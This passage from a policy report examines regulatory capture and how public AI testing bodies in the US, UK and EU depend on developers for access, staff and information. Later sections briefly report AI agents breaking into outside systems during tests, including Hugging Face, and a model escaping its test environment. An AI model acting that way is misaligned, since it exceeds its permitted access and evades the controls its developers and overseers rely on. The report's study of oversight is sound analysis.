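The FAA's chair of that committee, Ali Bahrami, later worked for the aircraft makers' trade association and then returned to run aviation safety at the FAA. Careers like this worry critics but prove little on their own. An official who wants a job in industry might go easy on future employers, or might be strict, because firms also pay for people who know the rules well and have shown they can enforce them.

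Several studies support the second possibility. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The revolving door and worker flows in banking regulation*, used CVs to trace the careers of American bank regulators. More people moved between regulators and private firms, in both directions, when enforcement was intense. If banks rewarded leniency with jobs, departures should have risen when enforcement was weak. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi think it more likely that people join a regulator partly to learn complicated rules, which makes them more valuable to banks.

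*The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes* (DeHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) examines 284 lawyers who worked on 336 accounting cases at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American financial markets. Those who later joined firms that defend companies against the commission had generally pursued their cases harder than the others. There was some evidence of the opposite among lawyers based in Washington.

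In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) found that American patent examiners approved more patents for firms that later hired them, and that these patents were of lower quality.

One possible reason for the difference is visibility. A lawyer's work in a big case is public and can impress a future employer, even one on the losing side. An examiner makes many small decisions that few people check, and so risks little by being lenient. The studies do not test this explanation, but a former Boeing engineer described something similar to The Seattle Times. He said that under the old system the representatives knew they would lose their livelihoods if they did not decide as the FAA would, and that this check had gone.

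Who pays the inspector also matters. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. These auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. The reports became more accurate, and those factories then cut their pollution. The original misreporting came more from the auditors' dependence on their clients than from any lack of skill.

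These findings don't support keeping industry experts out of agencies. At Boeing, the people who asked the right questions about MCAS were company employees, and the FAA's own engineers may have known too little to ask them. But the studies measure common events such as court cases, patents and pollution readings, so they cannot show whether industry experience makes a rare disaster more or less likely.

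### The bias of studying only disasters

An inquiry into a disaster looks at one regulator that failed and finds features that seem to explain why. Regulators that avoided disaster may have the same features, but this is hard to check because their internal emails are rarely published.

The table below uses invented figures for 1,000 regulators, 800 of which rely heavily on industry experts. Each row assumes a different effect of that reliance.

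| Effect of relying on industry experts | Disasters among the 800 that do | Disasters among the 200 that do not | Share of disasters where the regulator relied on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (5 percent of each group fail) | 40 | 10 | 80 percent |
| Harmful (10 percent against 5 percent) | 80 | 10 | 89 percent |
| Protective (4 percent against 8 percent) | 32 | 16 | 67 percent |

In every row, most disasters happened under regulators that relied on industry, even where that reliance halved the risk. A researcher who studied only the disasters therefore could not tell the rows apart. They would also need to know how many regulators without a disaster relied on industry.

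The House inquiry looked only at Boeing's delegation programme. In 2018 four American aircraft makers approved about 94 percent of the certification work on their own aircraft. Between 2010 and 2018, when the newer delegation system was fully in force, American airlines had one passenger death. On those figures, heavy delegation looks compatible with very safe flying.

That record is weaker evidence than it seems, though. Airliners stay in service for decades, so many of those flying had been certified under the older system. Both 737 MAX crashes happened to foreign airlines, so a count of American deaths leaves them out.

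Inquiries can partly overcome the bias by tracing how a failure happened. Emails and meeting notes show that information about MCAS stopped inside Boeing, which is evidence about this case whatever happened elsewhere, but they cannot show how often the same thing happens without a crash. The FAA's survey of its safety staff in 2019 and 2020 gives a rough idea of how employees saw the problem. Forty-three percent of respondents thought the agency did not delegate certification work appropriately, but only a quarter of the staff replied, and they did so after the crashes.

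## What do today's public AI testing bodies depend on, and have they changed course?

Japan's nuclear regulator and the FAA had legal authority over the companies they examined, even when they failed to use it. Two of the three best-known public bodies that test advanced AI models have no such authority. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, and UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, can examine an unreleased model only if its developer lets them. The third, the EU AI Office, gained powers of investigation in August 2026.

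### Legal basis, powers and money

The US Commerce Department set up CAISSI in late 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, within NIST, its standards and measurement agency. Congress did not create it, and developers cooperate with it voluntarily. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as "industry's primary point of contact" in the government for testing and joint research on commercial systems. CAISSI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (8 November 2026).

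UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It grew out of a government taskforce in 2023, and Parliament has given it no powers of its own. Both bodies are publicly funded, so, unlike the Gujarat auditors, they do not depend on fees from the companies they test. But they need access from developers, who can withdraw it at any time.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, created the AI Office in 2024 within its own civil service. The Office's powers come from the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, acting through the Office, has been able to:

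- demand documents from companies that put general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, on the European market;
- test a model, or appoint independent experts to test it, if the documents are not enough or if it suspects a risk on a very large scale;
- require a company to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model;
- fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

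For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the largest fine would be €600 million. Developers that had a model on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make it comply.

| | CAISSI | UK AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who created it | Commerce Department, 2023 | UK government, 2023 | European Commission, 2024 |
| Law behind its powers | None | None | AI Act |
| Source of money | US federal budget | UK government budget | EU budget |
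| How it gets access to a model | The developer agrees | The developer agrees | The developer agrees, or the Commission demands it |
| What it can do if a developer refuses | Nothing | Nothing | Fine the developer |
| Whether it can stop a model's use | No | No | Yes, within the EU |

The Act's compulsory access mainly covers models already on the market, whereas CAISI and UK AISI have tested some models before release. Voluntary access can therefore come earlier, but only while the company keeps offering it.

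Legal powers do not guarantee that officials will understand what a company hands over, as the FAA's experience with Boeing showed. The AI Office also has the job of promoting AI in Europe. The Minerals Management Service had a similar mix of aims before the Deepwater Horizon spill. The Office's powers are only a few months old, so it is too early to say whether either weakness will matter.

### What the testers need from developers

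To find out the worst a model can do, a tester has to switch off the safeguards that make it refuse dangerous requests, which an ordinary customer cannot do. In July 2026 CAISI and UK AISI compared Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with leading American models running without their usual safeguards. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes one of the tests, a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, and the best American models completed 28.5. With the safeguards on, the American models might have scored lower because they refused to continue.

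Testers need much less help with open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with enough computing power can run such a model and remove its safeguards. UK AISI had tested two Chinese open-weight models by July 2026, and planned to run the same tests on Kimi K3 once Moonshot released its weights. The two governments therefore have their freest access to Chinese models, while they need permission to test the more capable American ones properly.

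CAISSI gets that permission through voluntary agreements. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to its existing partners, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the opinion piece *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026). The piece argues that CAISSI's security tests may be rigorous but "are not independent of industry influence". Outsiders have trouble checking this because CAISSI has reportedly removed documents about the agreements from public view. It would help to know, for example, whether a developer can review or block a finding before publication.

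Tests increasingly require internal records because many new models work as agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on AI evaluation, told AP that an agent may book the right flight but make a serious mistake in the process, which a tester will miss without looking at every step. The government can record those steps itself in a laboratory test, but once agents are in use, most of the records belong to the developer or the customer.

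Public testing bodies also depend on AI companies for staff. According to Hatheway, nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, so public bodies recruit from the companies they test. Paul Christiano, the first head of safety at the American institute, had led a safety team at OpenAI, and Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's chief scientist, had worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. As with bank regulators and patent examiners, such careers alone are weak evidence of capture.

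CAISSI also gets tests from private firms. In autumn 2026 Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, released DualChem under a February 2025 research agreement with CAISSI. The test has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale tried it on about 30 leading models. On average they answered about half the questions correctly, and the best scored about 67 percent. Models usually answered even when they had identified a question as possibly dangerous.

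Scale asked the government which area of national security to start with, and the government chose the subject. Max Fenkell, Scale's policy chief, said the company could easily repeat the exercise in any field officials cared about, to give them "a true governmentwide testing capacity". With a budget of $10 million a year, CAISI would find it hard to refuse such an offer, and each new test would make Scale harder to replace.

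CAISI also has to trust Scale not to share the test questions. Fenkell stressed that they must stay secret, because models learn the answers to tests that circulate widely. But in June 2025, four months after Scale signed the agreement, Meta bought 49 percent of the company. Meta develops models that CAISI might want to test. There is no sign that Scale has shared the questions with Meta.

### How CAISSI's purpose changed

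The original institute worked mainly on the safety of American models. During the Biden administration, it published draft guidance to help developers find and reduce risks and tested models jointly with UK AISI, according to its early announcements on NIST's website.

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It went on testing for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and took on two new tasks: assessing the models of foreign rivals and resisting foreign rules that might burden American companies. A presentation by NIST (2026) in March listed five areas of focus:

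- spreading AI through the American economy;
- encouraging other countries to adopt American AI;
- tracking competition with China;
- supporting the secure deployment of American AI;
- protecting American AI from adversaries.

Only the fourth clearly covers the dangers of American models.

This is coalitional drift, and the evidence is unusually clear because a new administration changed the centre's purpose openly and in writing. The centre had no statute to amend, so the administration did not have to persuade Congress. The later changes are harder to classify because the administration has explained them less.

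In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, lost his job as the centre's director after four days. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, wrote to Lutnick that many people blamed the administration's hostility to Anthropic. The administration and the company had already fallen out that year over Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". A researcher's ties to a company usually raise the fear that he will favour it, but here they may have deprived the centre of a director whose expertise it needed.

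His successor, Chris Fall, left after about three months. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* that he had resigned, while Khanna cited reports that the White House had forced him out. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting head. In November AP reported that the centre still had no permanent leader.

On 2 June, during Fall's tenure, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It put the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency in charge of a secret process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the NSA decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". The three bodies were also to design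 a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government up to 30 days' access to such models before sharing them with other trusted partners. The order rules out using it to create a licensing system.

The order does not mention CAISSI. It requires officials to consult the commerce secretary, through the director of NIST. That requirement was added after a May draft that left Commerce out, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a client briefing by the lobbying firm BGR. The government has not published the framework, which was due on 1 August. CAISSI still covers more than the order, because the order's secret process deals only with cyberattacks, not biological or chemical weapons.

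Later in June, the White House got a model shut down without a licensing law. Officials worried that users could get round the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, a new Anthropic model. PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive* reported that Anthropic switched it off after the directive. A Wall Street Journal reporter told the programme that this was the first known case of the government telling a leading AI company to shut a model down. So the government has more influence over developers than voluntary access suggests, but that influence belongs to the White House. Developers and CAISSI have no published rule on when the White House will use it.

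On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" wherever the law allowed. CAISSI had to take its third name that autumn as a result, so the name is weak evidence of its purpose.

### Did CAISSI stop publishing?

On 9 June The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the centre to pause public reports of its model reviews while they carried out the new order. The Journal's unnamed sources linked the instruction to fears that people might use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, named National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials who gave the instruction. Some officials also told the Journal that the order assigned the centre's existing work to a new group.

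The administration has given no public reason. The order makes the cyber measurements secret but contains nothing about the centre's other reports. A White House spokeswoman said only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. Khanna asked Lutnick for a justification by 1 September. In October Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, complained that Commerce had not formally answered any of her oversight requests in nearly two years (House Science Committee Democrats, *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests*, 2026). She did not mention CAISI, but her complaint suggests that Khanna may wait a long time for an answer.

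The centre's website lists a series of publications after the pause that AP reported in November, so AP's statement that the centre "has stopped publishing its research" is too strong.

| Date in 2026 | What the centre published |
|---|---|
| 1 May | Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model |
| 9 June | (The Wall Street Journal reports the pause) |
| 17 July | Assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model |
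| 23 July | Joint test of Kimi K3 with UK AISI |
| After 14 August | An item on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model |
| Autumn | Key practices for handling incidents during AI training and testing |
| 24 November | Draft on measuring how much help AI gives its users |

NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) was a full evaluation, covering the model's general ability, its skill at cyberattacks and whether it would answer sensitive questions about biology. The centre finished it on 8 July and published it nine days later. The November draft came out after the AP report, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites public comments.

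But every model in the table is Chinese. This pattern began well before June, with evaluations of DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and of Kimi K2 Thinking that November (NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*). The Kimi K3 assessment reports the best American models' results as an average and doesn't name the models in the text. So the change of purpose in 2025 probably did more than the June instruction to limit what the public learns about American models.

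The centre's reliance on developers for access is a second possible explanation for the pattern. It loses no access by publishing an unfavourable report on a Chinese open-weight model, but an American developer might stop cooperating after one. Nobody has shown that this fear affected any decision, and the administration's stated priorities would produce the same pattern without it.

The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed the centre to check whether Chinese models repeated Chinese government talking points and censorship, and to publish the results where appropriate. The centre dropped this subject from its latest evaluations, according to press reports cited by Khanna. The omission is puzzling because it goes against the administration's own plan and does not obviously benefit any American company.

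Concern about the centre's silence came from both parties. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House to let it publish "to the extent possible" (Senator Budd's office, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). OpenAI had called for the centre to be stronger a week before the Journal's report. That is some evidence against the idea that the companies wanted it silenced, though a developer could support a public testing body and still not want its own model's faults published. The dispute between officials over who should test models explains the timing better.

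In August the Commerce Department removed a ban on political interference from its scientific integrity policy, including promises to guard against the suppression, delay or alteration of data, according to a September letter from the Senate Banking Committee (2026). The change followed a dispute over a Census Bureau report on noncitizen voting and had no known connection with AI. But Commerce oversees NIST, as Senator Wyden's office (2026) pointed out, and CAISI is part of NIST, so the centre's scientists can no longer rely on the old wording if someone wants to change a finding.

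### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The summer of 2026 brought several cases of AI agents breaking into systems outside their developers' control. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists four layers of control that the companies agreed to adopt:

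- controls that monitor models during training and use, and stop them from gaining access to systems they should not enter;
- an internal team that checks those controls and fixes faults;
- an independent external auditor;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the team and the auditor.

The accord is voluntary, and its text suggests only that turning the commitments into law may make sense "over time". The company hires its own auditor, as the Gujarat factories originally did. None of the four layers gives government testers a role, and the administration has not said how it will check that companies comply. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asked AP what role was left for government testing if the largest companies set up or hired their own evaluators.

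On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairmen are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. The Hindustan Times, citing an account of the charter, reported that Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members and that David Sacks, the venture capitalist who was Trump's first AI czar, takes part from outside government. None of the four leaders comes from the Commerce Department, which runs CAISSI.

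The Super Intelligence Force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), so its influence comes from the president and the offices its members hold. It must report to Trump within 120 days, by around the start of February 2027, on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation.

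The Force may recommend something stricter than the accord. Its charter reportedly includes the question of whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get round safeguards. According to MeriTalk (2026), Clayton said in October that the public wanted government to be "the cop on the beat", and cited an incident in which Anthropic's agents had submitted incomplete visa applications to the State Department. Mandatory reporting would make the government less dependent on companies choosing to disclose incidents. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the Force had no lasting strategy with congressional backing.

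### Closer to the White House

Two former officials, speaking anonymously, also told the AP that officials had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. They did not identify the office in the published account. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

Critics fear that officials could soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice sees a wider trend towards treating model safety as a national security matter, which calls for secrecy and leaves less room for consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

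Others told AP that the arrangement could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Some evidence supports this. In June, when the centre had few allies in the White House, the most important new testing work went to the NSA and the Treasury. NASA's planetary defence office also struggled with its low rank, and the stockpile's budget rose slightly after ASPR took it over. But by November there were no reports of extra money for CAISI.

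The informality is a problem whatever the motive. If a White House official asks by phone for a report to be delayed, there may be no record of the request, whereas Congress can see a written order and object to it.

### Did UK AISI change course too?

The British government renamed its institute in February 2025, four months before the US government renamed its own. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute and concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle also said the institute's work would not change, which seems inconsistent with dropping a subject.

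The timing gave critics grounds for suspicion. Days earlier, Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris. On the day of the announcement, the government also signed an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services, so it was testing the models of a company it also wanted as a partner.

In 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak described the institute's purpose as covering harms that ranged from bias and misinformation to the loss of human control over AI. On paper, the institute has since narrowed that purpose by dropping some of the less extreme harms. This was arguably a return to the core purpose of a body that guards against catastrophe, although people harmed by a biased system might reasonably see it as a retreat.

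UK AISI has kept publishing since then. In July 2026 it released results for two leading open-weight models, which it tested on individual hacking skills at four levels of difficulty and on long attacks against simulated networks. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 went beyond security to cover whether models could copy themselves and how far people relied on chatbots for emotional support, so some work on loss of control and on society continued under the new name.

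The evidence of drift is weaker in Britain than in the United States. UK AISI lost one subject from its remit and kept publishing, while CAISI changed its main purpose, lost two directors in four months and was ordered to pause its public reports. But the evidence on UK AISI comes from what it chose to publish. Developers also give it access voluntarily, and a list of publications would not show whether a developer had objected to a finding.

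### Research on AI companies' influence

Two studies have looked for capture in AI policy. For the first, published in 2024, Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy. The experts worried most that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or rules that favoured some goals over others. Fifteen of the 17 said that companies influenced policy by setting the agenda, and 13 mentioned direct advocacy. Ten described influence over academic researchers, and nine described control of information. Seven mentioned the companies' high status, and seven mentioned their effect on the media.

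These numbers count the experts who mentioned a channel, not how often companies used it or whether it worked. The interviews also predate the changes of 2025 and 2026, so they are best read as an early account of what insiders feared. The answers about information and status match what Kwak and Bagley described in banking.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories, drawn from a review of research and press coverage. The researchers then searched 100 news articles by hand for these mechanisms and found 249 instances. The most common involved shaping public debate and evading or disputing the law, for example on copyright, privacy and competition. The usual justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, that rules are red tape, and that the national interest requires speed.

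Their count of 100 news articles cannot show how common capture is in policy as a whole, because news covers conflict more than routine cooperation. Their definition is also much broader than Carpenter and Moss's. For example, a company that breaks copyright law and contests the case in court has harmed someone, but it has not necessarily turned a public policy towards its own interests. Neither study traces a decision from a company's request to an official's change of mind, and neither deals mainly with testing bodies.

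Researchers could trace one decision in the June order. The May draft allowed the government up to 90 days' access to a model before its developer shared it with other trusted partners. Some industry officials wanted to cut this to 14 days, according to BGR, and the signed order allowed 30. That is much closer to the industry's number than to the draft's, which fits the first signs of influence that Carpenter and Moss ask for. But evidence of why the White House chose 30 is missing. Officials may have yielded to the companies, or they may have concluded that longer delays would put American developers behind Chinese ones. Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, the president's first two AI advisers, had both come from venture capital and might have favoured a short period without any lobbying.

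## Which of these failures is a public AI safety agency most exposed to?

The failures at HHS, NASA and the three regulators came from a few conditions, such as a single supplier or a task without a budget. An AI agency is exposed to the same failures to the extent that it shares those conditions. The table compares seven of these conditions with those at CAISI and UK AISI, which test models with the developers' permission.

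| Condition | Where it did harm | Does an AI testing body share it? |
|---|---|---|
| A sole supplier | Anthrax vaccine; the Bayview plant | Yes, for access to any one unreleased model |
| Secret inventories | The stockpile | Yes; most test results stay private |
| An outdated target | 75 million doses of anthrax vaccine | Probably; models change within months |
| Expertise held by the overseen firm | Boeing and the FAA; Japan's nuclear regulator | Yes, strongly |
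| A duty without money | The asteroid survey; masks | CAISSI yes; UK AISI much less |
| Leaders free to redirect the agency | The stockpile's plans, slightly | CAISSI yes, strongly; UK AISI in part |
| No feedback | The stockpile; the reserved factories | In part; incidents are common but catastrophes are not |

No older case had all seven conditions, and one alone was seldom enough to cause failure. Emergent's hold on the stockpile came from its position as the only licensed maker, a target that went unrevised for a decade, and secrecy about contracts. The asteroid survey had a precise target and public progress figures, yet it fell far behind because Congress did not fund it, so good feedback alone cannot rescue an agency. VaxGen's contract fits the list worst, because HHS had a second candidate and its own scientists' doubts but signed without using either.

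Political redirection barely appears in the older cases, so any claim that it is the main danger for an AI agency has to rest on the AI bodies' own record, which is only three years long.

Four of the older cases (VaxGen, Emergent, Bayview and the missing masks) involve the same department, and most of those four involve the same company, so they provide less evidence than four independent cases would. Only the Japanese case comes from outside the United States. All the older cases were written about because something went wrong, so they show how a condition can do harm but not how often it does.

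### Several developers, but one source for each model

CAISI has agreements with five developers, but it still depends on each of them, because a developer is the only source of its model until it publishes the weights. A vaccine buyer can use any vaccine that works, but CAISI learns little about what Anthropic's newest model can do by testing OpenAI's.

Britain saw how much this matters in September 2026. Anthropic had not given UK AISI its Mythos 5.1 model, and the institute said in a letter that Anthropic had told it no organisation outside the United States had the model (The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). The White House then asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until American agencies had reviewed them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, described this as the second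 time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

Access returned after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri's *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reported that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied for the reversal. He avoided promising that it would last, saying that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

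Political redirection and dependence on developers can combine, as they did in this episode. A foreign government was able to disrupt a British agency's work because the agency depended on American firms for access.

Secrecy is a different kind of problem. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. The public has seen few of the results. As with the stockpile's inventory, the secrecy may be justified, but it stops outsiders from judging the work.

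### How exposure changes with the agency's job

A government could ask a public AI agency to do quite different work, and the older cases bear on each job differently.

| The agency's job | What it needs most | Where it is most exposed | Closest older case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests models | Access and expert staff | Redirection; dependence on developers | FAA engineers without Boeing's information |
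| Licenses models | Legal authority and expert staff | Capture by applicants; pressure to approve | Civil Aeronautics Board; the offshore drilling regulator |
| Funds safety research | Good judgement of unfinished work | Too few recipients; keeping them in business | BioShield; Emergent |
| Runs its own operations | Steady money and reliable contractors | Idle capacity; contractor dependence | Bayview; the stockpile |

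A developer that wanted a licence would have to hand over its model, so a licensing agency would not need to ask for access as a favour. But it would still need the developer to explain the model, and its decisions would be worth far more to industry than a tester's report. The airlines Stigler described benefited from a regulator that kept rivals out, and some people already suspect something similar in AI. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that when officials considered restricting Chinese models in July 2026, David Sacks argued that the push mainly served OpenAI and Anthropic, which he called a "duopoly". Sacks, a venture capitalist, may have interests of his own.

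*AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) proposes an industry-run body that could suspend a model, with a government agency above it. Developers' fees would let it pay market salaries, which would ease the staffing problem. Thomas admits that it might have only a dozen members, each with outsized political influence, while FINRA, the American brokers' body he uses as his model, has more than 3,000. He thinks large firms could gain little by writing burdensome rules, since building a leading model already costs billions of dollars. That is a fair answer about compliance costs, but it doesn't address Sacks's complaint about shutting out cheaper competitors altogether.

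A funder would run into the VaxGen problem early. Suppose it wants a tool that reliably detects when a model is hiding its abilities. Under BioShield, HHS could at least define delivery as a vaccine that met set requirements, but researchers haven't agreed on what would prove that such a tool works. The funder would have to pay for effort and rely on applicants' own estimates of their chances of success, as HHS relied on VaxGen's plans.

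The developers might also be the best-qualified applicants, because they have the models. If one specialist firm became the only maker of a tool that testers needed, it could warn, as Emergent did, that it would close without another order. Making many small grants would avoid most of these problems. Cavanaugh and Camilleri advise UK AISI not to become a research funder, though their reason is that the work would overstretch its technical staff.

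An agency that runs its own operations is less exposed to failure if it has regular work. Britain's central service for finding weaknesses in government computer systems has helped to cut the time it takes to fix them from 50 days to eight, Narayan said in October (Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*). Managers can see within weeks whether a service like that is getting worse. A team that existed only to contain a runaway model would be more like Bayview, with untested equipment and a budget that looked wasteful in every quiet year.

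Confidence in these comparisons is moderate for licensing, which has precedents in aviation and nuclear power, and lower for research funding, because the comparison with BioShield holds only if the contracts are large and the suppliers are few.

### Ranking the dangers for a testing body

CAISI's recent history suggests that a public AI safety agency is most exposed to redirection by political leaders, followed by dependence on developers for access, information and staff, then a mandate that the technology outgrows, and finally capture through purchasing. This ranking needs testing against the other two bodies. The numbers below are judgements, not measurements, based on how likely each failure is over the next few years and how badly it would damage the testing.

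| Failure | CAISSI | UK AISI | EU AI Office | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redirection by political leaders | 1 | 2 | 3 | High for CAISSI, moderate for UK AISI, low for the AI Office |
| Dependence on developers | 2 | 1 | 1 | High that it is in the top two, moderate on the order |
| A mandate outgrown by the technology | 3 | 3 | 2 | Moderate |
| Capture through purchasing | 4 | 4 | 4 | High while budgets stay small |

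**Redirection.** Political control has affected CAISSI's working arrangements as well as its purpose and leadership. Edwards reports that CAISSI renegotiated its earlier agreements with developers to match the commerce secretary's directives. Around April 2026 the secretary, Howard Lutnick, invited Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science policy office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to help run the centre. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relying on a report in The Information, says that by October the administration planned to move three of CAISSI's senior staff to the White House.

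Leaders can also ignore a testing body. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's Fable model days before it went offline in June, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that the findings apparently had little influence on the decision. Instead, several officials and business leaders whom the president listened to fought over the decision.

Still, a president can strengthen the centre as well as redirect it. Kratsios told a House hearing in July that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Congress may also press for change. Democrats won at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November, according to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so they would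 need about 40 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans.

UK AISI has no statutory powers either, yet its work changed much less, so an agency without a statute won't necessarily be redirected. This may be partly because it is close to the prime minister, whose AI adviser is also its chief technology officer. That protection depends on who is prime minister. The government once promised to put the institute on a statutory footing, according to Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. In November 2026 a Commons committee still listed the lack of legal powers over model access as a gap in British law.

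Well-meant proposals may also redirect UK AISI. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want it to help build a domestic industry that tests and certifies AI. The government thinks this industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. They say this would take a conscious political decision to widen the institute's mandate. An institute with an industry to promote might find it awkward to report that the industry's tests are poor.

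**Dependence on developers** ranks second for CAISSI only because Washington has other ways to put pressure on American firms. A developer that refused to cooperate with CAISSI would risk a response from a White House that has already got one model shut down without a licensing law. Dependence ranks first for UK AISI because the British government has no such leverage. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, notes that most of the best models come from firms in the United States and China, beyond Britain's legal reach.

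Information and staff are harder to secure than access. A government could order a developer to hand over a model, but it can't order the engineers who understand the model to work for the government. Kratsios told the hearing that people able to test models could easily earn more in private firms. For the same reason, dependence is the failure the EU AI Office is most exposed to, despite its legal powers.

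**An outgrown mandate.** The incidents of 2026 suggest that third place is a little low for this failure. OpenAI's models broke into the AI firm Hugging Face during one of OpenAI's own tests. In August Meta disclosed that one of its models had got into an outside service while the security firm Irregular was testing the model, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. A public body that examines a model shortly before its release would have been too late to prevent either incident.

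The EU's law may have the same gap, because it generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that experts doubt the law covers these incidents, while a Commission official thinks it can apply when a model escapes its test environment and affects the European market. This dispute began within weeks of the AI Office gaining its powers, whereas the stockpile's target for anthrax vaccine took about a decade to look wrong.

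Jake Taylor, who set up the American centre and now runs an AI company, argues more generally in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) that the ability to check AI systems is not growing along with what they can do.

Reducing one of these dangers can increase the other. A detailed statute would make CAISI harder to redirect, but Congress would have to amend it whenever the technology changed. At present the commerce secretary can change the centre's purpose in a day, whether the change is good or bad.

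**Capture through purchasing.** Suppliers have little to gain from capturing CAISSI. Its whole budget is about 4 percent of the yearly value of Emergent's 2011 anthrax contract. Even the $100 million a year that Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsored a bill to write CAISSI into law, thinks it needs would be less than half of that value. However, firms can influence a testing body without selling it anything, and Wei and colleagues count an agency too poor to enforce its policies as one possible result of capture. Nobody has shown that companies caused CAISSI's small budget.

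The ranking leaves out lack of money, which was the asteroid survey's problem. CAISI received $10 million three years in a row while the models it tests improved greatly. For CAISI, lack of money probably ranks about level with the outgrown mandate. It matters much less for UK AISI, which has far more to spend.

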